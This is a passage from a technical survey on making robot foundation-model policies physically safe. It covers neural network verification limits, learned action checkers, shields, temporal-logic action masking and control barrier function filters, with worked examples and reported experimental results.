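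The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. OpenVLA has about seven billion, roughly 50 times as many. VLA models have transformer backbones, and one of the competition's test sets is devoted to transformers. Its two image classifiers have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of OpenVLA's. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the designers made these classifiers shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. Another test set, whose networks generate images of a vehicle ahead, also includes transformers. Its networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

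Verification has produced some results for models with about a hundred million parameters. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans aircraft logistics for Airbus. The verifier proved that the model was robust to 5% changes to its inputs on four of ten sample problems, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average.

Such results can look stronger than they are when the network has many parameters, because the proof may cover only a tiny set of inputs. The properties checked for the 138-million-parameter classifier concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Another test set, intended for indoor robots, checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a robot's camera moves between two frames.

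Proofs about small networks can be more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. The competition includes a family of 13,000-parameter networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. They have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a verifier can cover a whole range of flight situations.

### A camera and a controller together

Some researchers have verified complete control loops that include a camera. In the latest example, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The state $s$ has only two variables, distance and speed.

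The method divides the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, it resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% unresolved. The greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. With colour images, the method resolved just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and the team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 hours.

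The colour version also needed a simpler distance estimator. The original one uses attention, the central operation in transformers, and has 1.73 million parameters. In ten hours of computing, the method verified 10 cells with that network and 120 with a smaller convolutional one. If attention makes verification this slow at under two million parameters, verifying a VLA model's backbone is far from feasible for now.

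These proofs do not cover a real camera. One step of the loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\, C(P(s_t))\big)$$

Here $P$ turns the state into an image, $C$ turns the image into an action, and $f$ models how the car moves. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that a real camera provides no formula for $P$ that a verifier could apply to a set of states. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replace the camera with a network that generates images. In the greyscale case, the generated images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 (1 means identical) to camera frames held back for testing, and those frames come from a driving simulator. The team acknowledges that no formal result links the generator to the camera it replaces.

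### Obstacles other than size

Even a verifier that could handle seven billion parameters in a second would need a description of the set $X$ of all images in which a person is near to prove that the arm with the knife always slows down near a person. People may be seated or crawling, wear any clothes, and appear partly hidden or reflected in an oven door. The set of all images within a small distance of one photograph is easy to describe, but it contains the same person in the same pose with slightly different pixels. A second network could decide which images contain a person, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

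A proof about one output also doesn't show that the resulting motion is safe. A verifier might establish that the policy never commands more than half a metre per second, but whether the arm then hits someone depends on its brakes, its position and the person's movements. To rule out a collision, the proof has to cover the network together with a model of the robot and its surroundings over many steps. Akinwande and colleagues could do this because their car has two state variables and the obstacle stands still.

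For many policies, the property is false as well as hard to prove. Preference training leaves a small probability on unsafe actions, so if the property has to hold for every action the policy could sample, a perfect verifier would return a counterexample. Developers could instead verify the policy with greedy decoding or a limited range of noise, but they would then have to run it that way too.

### Networks that satisfy a constraint by design

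Developers can also choose an architecture that makes the proof easy. The simplest example is a final layer that squashes any number into a fixed range, so the policy cannot command more than a chosen top speed, whatever its weights or inputs. But this limit is the same in every situation, so a speed low enough to be safe beside a person would be needlessly slow in an empty kitchen.

POLICEd RL, which Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr introduced in 2024, makes the constraint depend on the robot's state. It creates a buffer region in front of the forbidden states and forces the policy network to be affine there, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An affine function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so checking the corners is enough to show that the policy pushes the robot back everywhere in the buffer, provided the check includes a margin for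 how far the robot's dynamics depart from linear.

This works well when the policy's input is a short list of positions and speeds. The number of corners doubles with each input dimension, so a box with two dimensions has four corners and a box of 32-by-32 greyscale images has $2^{1024}$. The constraint also has to be a linear inequality in the state, which is easier to write for the distance to a wall than for the presence of a person.

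Corsi and colleagues keep the large model but verify only a small network placed after it. In one version, the VLA model SmolVLA condenses the image and instruction into a summary of 16 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 neurons combines this summary with 11 laser distance readings and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go forward. The analysis covers every possible summary, so the result does not depend on whether the summary represents the scene correctly.

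For this version, the verifier certified 91.2% of the module's possible inputs in about 45 minutes. A shield checks the actions for the remaining inputs. In simulation, the shield cut the violation rate from 2.7% to zero, while the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot running a related policy had collisions in 27.8% of episodes with the shield off and none with it on.

The certificate is weaker than a proof for every input, because the verifier relies on sampling. The verifier aims to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. A robot that spent much of its time in that 0.5% would commit violations far more often than 0.5% of the time. The rules also cover only what the distance sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues note that their module cannot detect, for example, that a glass cup should not go near the edge of a table.

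### Learned checkers

Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to judge each candidate action before the robot executes it. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026), by Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, proposes a partly learned check of this type. The paper calls a proposed movement physically admissible if some control signal within the robot's limits could produce it. The check tests whether the robot could get from each predicted state to the later ones in time, whether the movement changes too abruptly, and whether a learned model of the robot predicts the same result from the same actions. If the policy also makes direct long-range forecasts, the check compares them with chains of shorter ones.

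Or tested this on recordings of a simple task, pushing an object across a flat surface, with deliberately corrupted movements mixed in. The full check blocked 87.7% of the invalid proposals and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the valid ones. A plain measure of prediction error did better on both counts, at 89.2% and 4.7%. The full check has the advantage of also reporting which condition failed.

A physically admissible movement can still be unsafe. Swinging a knife into someone's arm is physically possible, so even a perfect version of this check would allow it. According to Or, passing the check does not imply safety. A rejection can be more conclusive, because a robot with certified limits provably cannot execute a movement that exceeds them.

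*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging danger. It trains a checker, a network that takes in the instruction, the camera image, the robot's joint positions and a candidate chunk of five steps, and estimates whether the chunk is valid. The labels come from another network's estimate of how well the task will go, with penalties for failures such as collisions and dropped objects. On about 100,000 test chunks, the checker passed 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. In simulation, it raised a VLA model's average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%.

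When Pre-VLA rejects a chunk, the policy generates another, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot executes the one with the best score. This may be sensible for finishing tasks, but if all five are dangerous, the robot executes a dangerous one whatever the checker predicts. The system also skips the check for the first 20 steps of each task. A safety system would need to check from the start and have a fallback such as braking.

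Even so, a checker with a 2% miss rate could be valuable. In the earlier example, the aligned policy chose an unsafe action with probability 0.00037 per decision, which gave a 31% chance of at least one over five minutes. If a checker missed 2% of those actions, independently of the policy's own errors, that chance would fall to about 0.7%.

The checker and the policy probably don't fail independently, though, because they often rely on the same information. A person half hidden behind a cupboard door is hard for both to detect. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar case in which a warehouse robot has an out-of-date map. The planner proposes a shortcut through a blocked aisle, and the controller accepts it because it uses the same map. Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, since the checker could wrongly accept any new dangerous candidate.

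The 2% is therefore empirical evidence about one simulator and one policy. With independent samples from real use, it could become a statistical bound, with the same $3/n$ arithmetic as any other test. Proving that the checker never passes an inadmissible action would mean verifying this for every camera image and every candidate chunk. That would require a definition of the dangerous images, and the checker was trained to avoid needing one.

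## How can unsafe actions be masked during generation?

Masking removes forbidden actions from a policy's options before the policy picks one, so their probability is exactly zero. It suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, and it requires an explicit rule and a model that predicts where each action leads. In several experiments that met both requirements, simulated robots obeyed their rules in every trial. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong or if the check covers too few future steps, because the robot can then reach a situation where every remaining action breaks the rule.

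### Computing the allowed actions in advance

Shield synthesis, the classical approach, treats safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings. Engineers write a rule and a simplified model of the robot's world with finitely many states. At each turn the robot chooses an action, and the surroundings respond in the most harmful way the model permits. The robot wins if it can obey the rule forever. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

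Suppose a robot moves among four floor tiles that form a square. The top row is carpet and a landing, and the bottom row is a wet floor and a stairwell. The robot must never enter the stairwell, but on the wet floor it may slide into the stairwell whatever action it takes.

The algorithm starts with the set $S$ of states that satisfy the rule, and repeatedly removes those from which the robot cannot be sure of staying in the set:

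$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, x \in W_k : \text{some } a \text{ gives } f(x,a,w) \in W_k \text{ for every } w \,\}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $a$ the robot's action and $w$ the response of the surroundings. $S$ contains every tile except the stairwell. The first pass removes the wet floor, because the robot could slide there whatever action it takes. The second pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The remaining tiles, carpet and landing, are the winning region, which is the largest controlled invariant set in this model. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in that region.

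| Tile | Stay | Move sideways | Move up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet (top left) | allowed | allowed | blocked: leads to the wet floor |
| Landing (top right) | allowed | allowed | blocked: leads to the stairwell |
| Wet floor (bottom left) | may slide | leads to the stairwell | may slide |

A check of the next tile alone would let the robot step from the carpet onto the wet floor, which satisfies the rule.

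The same method handles rules about the past. If the robot must stay off the landing after a spill, the model also records whether the robot has spilled anything, which doubles the number of states. Each additional fact multiplies that number again, and in the worst case the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. Nobody can list every state of a real kitchen as seen through a camera, so these shields work on coarse summaries.

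*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) builds such a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. A language model translates each command into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, posture and foot contacts. Another 20 bits describe conditions including the terrain, slope and battery level. The rules use these fields to require, for example, that the speed level not exceed 3 on slippery ground and that the robot not gallop on steep slopes. Software computes the shield once, before the robot starts. At run time, the shield looks up its current state in a table, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and replaces only commands that would break a rule.

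In 480 runs of 1,000 steps each, the unshielded robot broke the rules 495 times under a person's commands and 560 times under an automatic planner's. With the shield, it never broke them. Rodríguez and Sánchez also sent the planner an explanation of each correction. In longer runs, this reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, and the shield still had to block the rest.

Those zeros apply only to the written rules. The shield limits the robot's speed on slippery ground but does not guarantee that the robot will stay upright at that speed. In a test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the robot had 104 instability events without the shield, and the paper gives no figure with it. The shield also lowered the robot's average speed level in this test from about 11 to 7.

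### A language for rules about time

Many rules for robots involve deadlines or distances, and signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing them. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance $d$ from the blade to the person is at least 0.3 metres". Three operators add time:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("globally") requires $\varphi$ to hold at every step from $a$ to $b$
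- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") requires $\varphi$ to hold at one or more of those steps
- $\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") requires $\varphi$ to hold until $\psi$ becomes true, which must happen between steps $a$ and $b$

The rule for the knife over 100 steps is $G_{[0,100]}(d \ge 0.3)$. A robot with a low battery might have the rule $F_{[0,60]}(\text{at charger})$.

STL also defines robustness, which measures how clearly a movement satisfies or breaks a rule. For a single comparison, robustness is the margin, here $d - 0.3$. For "globally" it is the smallest margin in the time window, and for "eventually" the largest. If the blade passes the person at 0.50, 0.42 and then 0.35 metres, the robustness of the knife rule is 0.05 metres. If the blade then comes as close as 0.20 metres, the robustness falls to −0.10 metres, and the negative sign means the movement broke the rule.

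### Hard and soft decoding

Checking whether a robot's "move forward" token is safe requires predicting where the robot will end up, whereas checking a language model's output against a grammar requires only the tokens. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath et al., 2025) therefore adds a simple motion model to the decoder, the part of the policy that uses scores to choose an action. The method requires access to those scores and an estimate of the robot's position, but no retraining.

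Let $z_i$ be the policy's score for action $i$. SafeDec predicts the state that the action leads to, appends it to the path so far, and tests the result against an STL formula $\varphi$. Hard decoding then changes the scores to

$$\tilde z_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the predicted path violates } \varphi \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a probability of exactly zero. The other actions keep their relative probabilities.

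Soft decoding uses the robustness $r_i$ of the predicted path instead:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \kappa\, e^{\alpha r_i}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the bonus depends on robustness, and $\kappa$ weights the bonus relative to the policy's own scores. After the softmax, the probability of an action is proportional to $\pi(a_i)\exp(\kappa e^{\alpha r_i})$. This has the same form as the optimum of preference alignment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so in both cases a finite bonus or reward cannot reduce an action's probability to zero.

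Suppose the arm with the knife can hold its speed, brake or turn away, and these actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The predicted robustness is −0.10 for holding speed, 0.10 for braking and 0.05 for turning away. The table uses $\alpha = 1$.

| Action | Policy alone | Hard decoding | Soft, $\kappa = 10$ | Soft, $\kappa = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed (breaks the rule) | 0.665 | 0 | 0.232 | about 0.000000005 |
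| Brake | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0.632 | 0.998 |
| Turn away | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.136 | 0.002 |

With a large $\kappa$, soft decoding makes the unsafe action extremely rare. But it also nearly eliminates turning away, a safe action that might suit the task better. Hard decoding removes only the unsafe action.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both methods on three policies for household navigation, in tasks such as "find an alarm clock". They also tested a filter that lets the policy choose any action but makes the robot turn on the spot whenever that action would break the rule. In each pair of numbers, the first is the percentage of 200 simulated episodes that obeyed an obstacle-avoidance rule, and the second is the percentage that completed the task.

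| Method | SPOC | FLaRe | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Filter | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Hard decoding | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Soft decoding | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Hard decoding reduced task success by 1 to 10 percentage points. Soft decoding reduced it by 6.5 points for SPOC and slightly raised it for the other two policies, but 7% to 17% of its episodes broke the rule. A second rule required the robot to stay inside permitted areas. Hard decoding again followed the rule in every episode but reduced task success by 5 to 13.5 points, while soft decoding followed it in 80% to 95.5% of episodes.

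Hard decoding completed more tasks than the filter in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 points. One likely reason is that hard decoding falls back on the policy's next choice, which is often useful, whereas the filter falls back on turning on the spot, which makes no progress.

The version of SafeDec presented at ICML 2026 adds rules that depend on the robot's history, such as never returning to a room after leaving it. Kapoor and colleagues report in their conference poster that SafeDec substantially reduced safety costs for policies already trained for safety.

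The 100% figures alone would be weak evidence, since 200 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.5%. The stronger argument is that forbidden actions have zero probability, so the robot can break the rule only if the prediction is wrong or no permitted action remains. To test wrong predictions, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step, or 5% of a forward step and 3.3% of a turn. They describe the drop in rule-following as relatively small. That is encouraging for everyday reliability, but any drop under hard decoding shows that the guarantee depends on the motion model. A safety margin around each obstacle would help, but no fixed margin covers every error, because normally distributed errors have no maximum size.

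Kapoor and colleagues introduced soft decoding because strict masking can reduce task success, and they argue that it also handles model errors better. If a slightly wrong model classifies a safe action as unsafe, soft decoding still lets the robot choose it, but it also lets the robot choose actions that are in fact unsafe.

### When no permitted action remains

SafeDec's hard mask checks whether the path up to the next predicted state breaks the rule. In the four-tile example, this check would let the robot step onto the wet floor. From there, any action might send it into the stairwell, so a cautious mask would set every score to minus infinity and leave the robot with no action.

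This problem probably did not arise in the obstacle-avoidance trials because the simulated robot could always turn on the spot and the obstacles did not move, so a robot outside them could stay outside. For such a robot, the safe set is already controlled invariant, so looking one step ahead is enough. An arm that needs 10 centimetres to stop does not have this option, so its mask must also allow for the stopping distance.

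A policy that builds each action from several tokens can reach a point where no choice of the remaining tokens makes the action safe. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per step, and the last one controls the gripper. Suppose the first six tokens already specify a large swing towards a seated person. Opening or closing the gripper does not make the swing safe, so a mask on the last token would have to forbid all 256 values. The decoder must therefore check at each earlier token whether the action can still be completed safely. It cannot try every combination, because seven tokens with 256 possible values each give about 72 quadrillion.

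### Weighing the futures an action leaves open

A mask can also leave the robot safe but unable to finish its task. Nguyen and colleagues derived how a decoder should choose if it knew which actions still lead to safe completion. Let $h$ be everything the policy has received and done so far. In the simplest case, the answer is Bayes' rule:

$$q^*(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\; P(\text{safe completion} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{safe completion} \mid h)}$$

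The policy's probability for each action is multiplied by the chance that the same policy, continuing from there, will finish the task safely. The full version adds weights $\eta$ for reward and $\lambda$ for cost:

$$q^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\; e^{\eta R(h,a) - \lambda C(h,a)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe completion}\}\; e^{\eta R' - \lambda C'} \,\big|\, h, a\big]$$

$R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost predictable from the action itself, and $R'$ and $C'$ are those that depend on what happens afterwards. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for futures in which the robot completes the task safely and 0 otherwise. An action that leads to no such future has a probability of exactly zero.

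To adapt the paper's small numerical example to the knife, suppose the arm can carry it to the sink by four routes. The first passes too close to the person. The second ends behind a kettle, where the arm is safe but the policy never steers it out. The third goes through a narrow gap and succeeds one time in four. The fourth goes the long way round and always succeeds.

| Route | Policy alone | Only the rule-breaking route masked | Chance of safe completion | Ideal choice |
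|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the person | 59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the kettle | 30% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 7% | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| Long way round | 4% | 9% | 100% | 67% |

Masking the first route makes the arm much more likely to get stuck behind the kettle. The ideal rule most often picks the route to which the policy assigns the lowest probability.

The chance of safe completion is hard to calculate during operation. Nguyen and colleagues prove how many simulated futures are enough to identify the best action. For this example, their bound gives about 1,600 simulations per route for 95% confidence. Their main practical method, VICS-G, runs no simulations and instead scores actions by the policy's own preference, recent costs and collisions, and whether the robot has been repeating itself.

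The VICS-G decoder first samples an action from the policy as usual. A gate triggers a comparison with the policy's 12 most likely actions only if the sampled action repeats a failed or collision-linked move, ends the task too early, or is explicitly forbidden.

The method gives no guarantee because of this gate. If the policy samples the route behind the kettle and the arm has not failed there before, the gate accepts it without examining the alternatives. If the gate intervenes but no candidate passes the later checks, the robot executes the original action anyway. The theorem about choosing the best action applies only when the decoder replaces the original action. Even then, it assumes that the score ranks some viable action above every dead end, which the experiments do not establish.

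Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on the three Safety-CHORES tasks, with both ordinary and safety-trained policies. It reduced average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. The largest reduction was for the ordinary policy on the navigation task, from 7.965 to 3.385 per episode. A soft decoder modelled on the one in SafeDec reduced safety cost by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Some of that decoder's reduction came from shorter episodes, because a robot that stops early has less time to hit objects.

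How much VICS-G gains from considering the future is unclear. Removing only the part of the score meant to estimate future prospects produced no change in cost or violations that was clearly different from zero. On the navigation task with the ordinary policy, including that part reduced task success by 3 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the simpler effect of not repeating moves that have just failed. The monitor also received safety costs directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them.

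A variant that simulates the future performed slightly better. It does this once per episode, near the start, running four simulations for each of up to three actions. On the fetching task, the share of episodes completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more of the 172 episodes.

### Rules with deadlines

A one-step check is particularly poor at enforcing deadlines. A robot that must reach its charger within 60 steps can drive away from it for 59 steps without breaking the rule, although by then it can no longer get there in time.

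Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, solve this with a second policy designed only to satisfy the formula. Before each decision, their software simulates taking each candidate action and then following this backup policy until the deadline. It keeps the action only if the whole simulated path satisfies the formula. If the charger is 6 metres away and the robot covers 0.2 metres per step, a direct drive takes 30 steps, ignoring turns. With a deadline 60 steps away, the robot has 30 steps to spare. It can follow its main policy until the remaining steps are just enough to reach the charger, after which the mask leaves only actions that move it towards the charger.

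Let $A_t$ be the set of actions that pass the test at step $t$. The new probabilities are

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{P_t} \ \text{ for } a \in A_t, \qquad \pi^*(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad P_t = \sum_{a \in A_t} \pi(a)$$

This is the smallest possible change to the policy, as measured by KL divergence. For any distribution $q$ that gives zero probability to the forbidden actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log P_t$$

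The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $q = \pi^*$. The change is therefore $-\log P_t$, which grows as the policy gives less probability to the permitted actions.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove by induction that the robot will satisfy the formula if the motion model is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the starting state. At the start, the backup policy's action passes the test, so $A_0$ is not empty. Any action that passes leads to a state from which the backup policy can still succeed, so the next set is not empty either, and this continues until the robot has satisfied the formula.

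The proof assumes there are no disturbances. If the robot slips, it may reach a state where no action passes the test. The software then follows the backup policy, which may fail. To cover disturbances, the software would have to test each action against every disturbance the model allows, as a shield does. The method also assumes a map of the walls, large furniture and any area named in the formula.

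In one demonstration, a robot had to find an alarm clock in a simulated house that had one in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a rule restricting its actions, the policy went to the bedroom. With a rule that banned the bedroom and required a stop at the charger within 150 steps, the robot charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom. The instruction and the network's weights were the same in both runs.

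A larger test required the robot to visit three areas within 180 steps and avoid two others while it looked for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray paired each of three main policies with each of two backup policies and ran each pair 200 times. All 1,200 runs satisfied the formula, while the unmodified policies never did. The table shows how often the robot also found the laptop.

| Main policy | Unmodified | With the first backup policy | With the second backup policy |
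|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The quality of the backup policy affects usefulness even when safety is the same. A backup policy that takes inefficient routes needs more time in reserve, so the mask forbids more of the main policy's choices. SPOC lost the most in both cases. It was trained only by imitation, which may have left it less able to recover when the mask pushed it off its usual path.

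### Giving the policy the rule as an input

These masks need a list of action scores, which flow-matching policies do not have. One alternative is to give the policy the STL formula as input and train it to comply. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with the VLA model π0.5 on a simulated drone in a warehouse. A small network converts the formula into tokens, which the policy receives along with the camera images and the instruction, so the user can change the rule without retraining.

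The policy first learns to imitate flights that satisfy their formulas. It is then aligned using a form of identity preference optimisation on 13,494 pairs of flights, where one flight in each pair clearly satisfies a formula and the other clearly breaks it. Software labels the flights by calculating their robustness, which avoids the oversights of human annotators and makes the experiment a favourable test of what preference training can achieve.

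| Formulas in the test | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Task success before | Task success after | Worst robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% | −1.62 |
| New thresholds or times | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% | −3.79 |
| New structures | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% | −2.46 |

The policy learned to use the formula, even with structures it had not seen before, and its task success fell by at most 1.8 points. But 18% to 25% of flights still broke their rule, some by a wide margin. The formula influences which actions are likely, but nothing checks the chosen action against it. Without this check, Logic-VLA needs no motion model or backup policy in flight, and the policy can respond to a rule about position using only its cameras.

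Wang and colleagues also trained versions that directly maximised robustness instead of learning from preferences. On the formulas used in training, doubling the weight on robustness raised satisfaction only from 76.2% to 78.8% and reduced task success from 68.5% to 45.0%.

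## How can a filter correct continuous motor commands?

A safety filter replaces an inadmissible motor command with the nearest admissible one. It works on the continuous outputs of flow-matching policies, which have no list of action scores to mask. In simulation, filters attached to VLA models have reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66–83% to 9–31%. In theory, the filters guarantee zero collisions, but only if the robot matches its model, and most of these filters protect only part of the arm.

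### A speed limit that depends on distance

Most of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the command changes the margin $h$, and the positive number $\alpha$ limits how fast the margin may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all at the boundary, where $h = 0$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one command that meets this condition. *AegisFlow* (2026) gives the general definition, which replaces $\alpha h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$.

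The condition is enough to keep the robot safe because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, h(0)$$

A margin that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative.

Suppose a gripper has a margin $h$ of 0.2 metres to a vase and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. If the gripper approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ metres per second. If the policy outputs 0.7 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.4. The limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at a margin of 0.1 metres, and to 0.02 metres per second at 0.01 metres.

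A real gripper moves in three dimensions, so the filter has to choose among many acceptable velocities. It picks the one closest to the policy's command by solving

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot u \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and computers solve small ones in about a millisecond. With a single constraint there is even a formula for the answer:

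$$u^* = u_{\text{policy}} + \max\big(0,\; -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot u_{\text{policy}}\big)\, \frac{\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|^2}$$

The correction acts only along $\nabla h$, the direction that leads away from the vase. If the gripper was also moving sideways at 0.3 metres per second, it keeps that sideways speed. Each further obstacle adds a constraint.

A moving obstacle changes $h$ even when the gripper stands still. If a person's hand approaches at 0.1 metres per second, then $\dot h = -v - 0.1$ and the limit on $v$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3 metres per second. If the hand approaches at 0.6 metres per second, the gripper has to retreat at at least 0.2 metres per second. The filter needs the hand's speed to compute these limits.

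### What the proof requires

The proof holds if the robot starts in the safe set, $h$ reflects the true distances, the model correctly predicts how each command changes $h$, and a suitable command always exists. In their survey, Kim and colleagues summarise this by saying that safe control provides rigorous tools "under modeled dynamics".

The vase example assumed that the gripper can change speed instantly, but real motors have limits. A gripper that can slow down by only 1 metre per second squared needs at least 0.245 metres to stop from 0.7 metres per second, so it overshoots the 0.2-metre margin. Following the shrinking speed limit also requires a deceleration of $\alpha v$, which is 0.8 metres per second squared at 0.4 metres per second. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot work faster near obstacles but requires stronger braking.

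Engineers can build the limit into $h$ by subtracting the stopping distance from the gap, as in the earlier example of the robot braking before a counter. Many filters for arms instead assume the robot can set its velocity directly. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) does this for an arm's joint speeds, and states that the guarantee carries over to the arm's full dynamics if the motors track the commanded speeds closely enough. It adds that a fast obstacle can require the arm to retreat faster than its joints can move.

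Computers also issue commands at intervals. If the gripper holds 0.4 metres per second for a 0.8-second action chunk, it travels 0.32 metres and ends 0.12 metres past the boundary, even though the command satisfied the condition when the filter checked it. Holding a command for $\tau$ seconds changes the margin from $h$ to $h - \alpha h \tau$, which stays non-negative only if $\alpha\tau \le 1$. For $\alpha = 2$, the filter must therefore run at least twice a second, and much more often if the obstacle can move.

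A discrete-time version of the condition avoids this problem by constraining the next state directly:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

After $t$ steps the margin is at least $(1-\gamma)^t h(x_0)$. This version can be harder to solve, because $h(x_{t+1})$ is usually not a linear function of the command.

### Filters attached to VLA models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced AEGIS in *VLSA* and describe it as the first method to combine control barrier functions with VLA models. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position in space. Software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the measured points, and the filter keeps a second ellipsoid, drawn around the gripper, from touching the first. The filter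 takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, roughly 2% of the control cycle.

The same team built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks, either next to the target object or directly in the robot's path. Later work on filters also uses this benchmark.

AEGIS does not update the obstacle's position after the episode begins, so it offers little protection if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow vision-language model with information from inside the policy. Each attention head in a transformer determines how strongly different parts of the input influence the head's output. Park and colleagues found one head in the VLA model π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If the attention is too evenly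 spread to identify a target, KNOWS treats all tracked objects as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

Both filters protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds one constraint to the quadratic program. Software tracks a few image points on the hazard and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match every five steps.

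Wilkinson and colleagues protect the entire arm and whatever it is holding. They divide the space around the robot into small cells, mark those that contain obstacles, and compute $h$ by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ in free space, with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{ on obstacle surfaces}$$

In two dimensions, the solution resembles a rubber sheet pinned down around the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. It gives one smooth barrier function for a cluttered scene of any shape. By contrast, a single ellipsoid around a mug with a handle would also block a lot of empty space. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points so that the surface between them is also safe.

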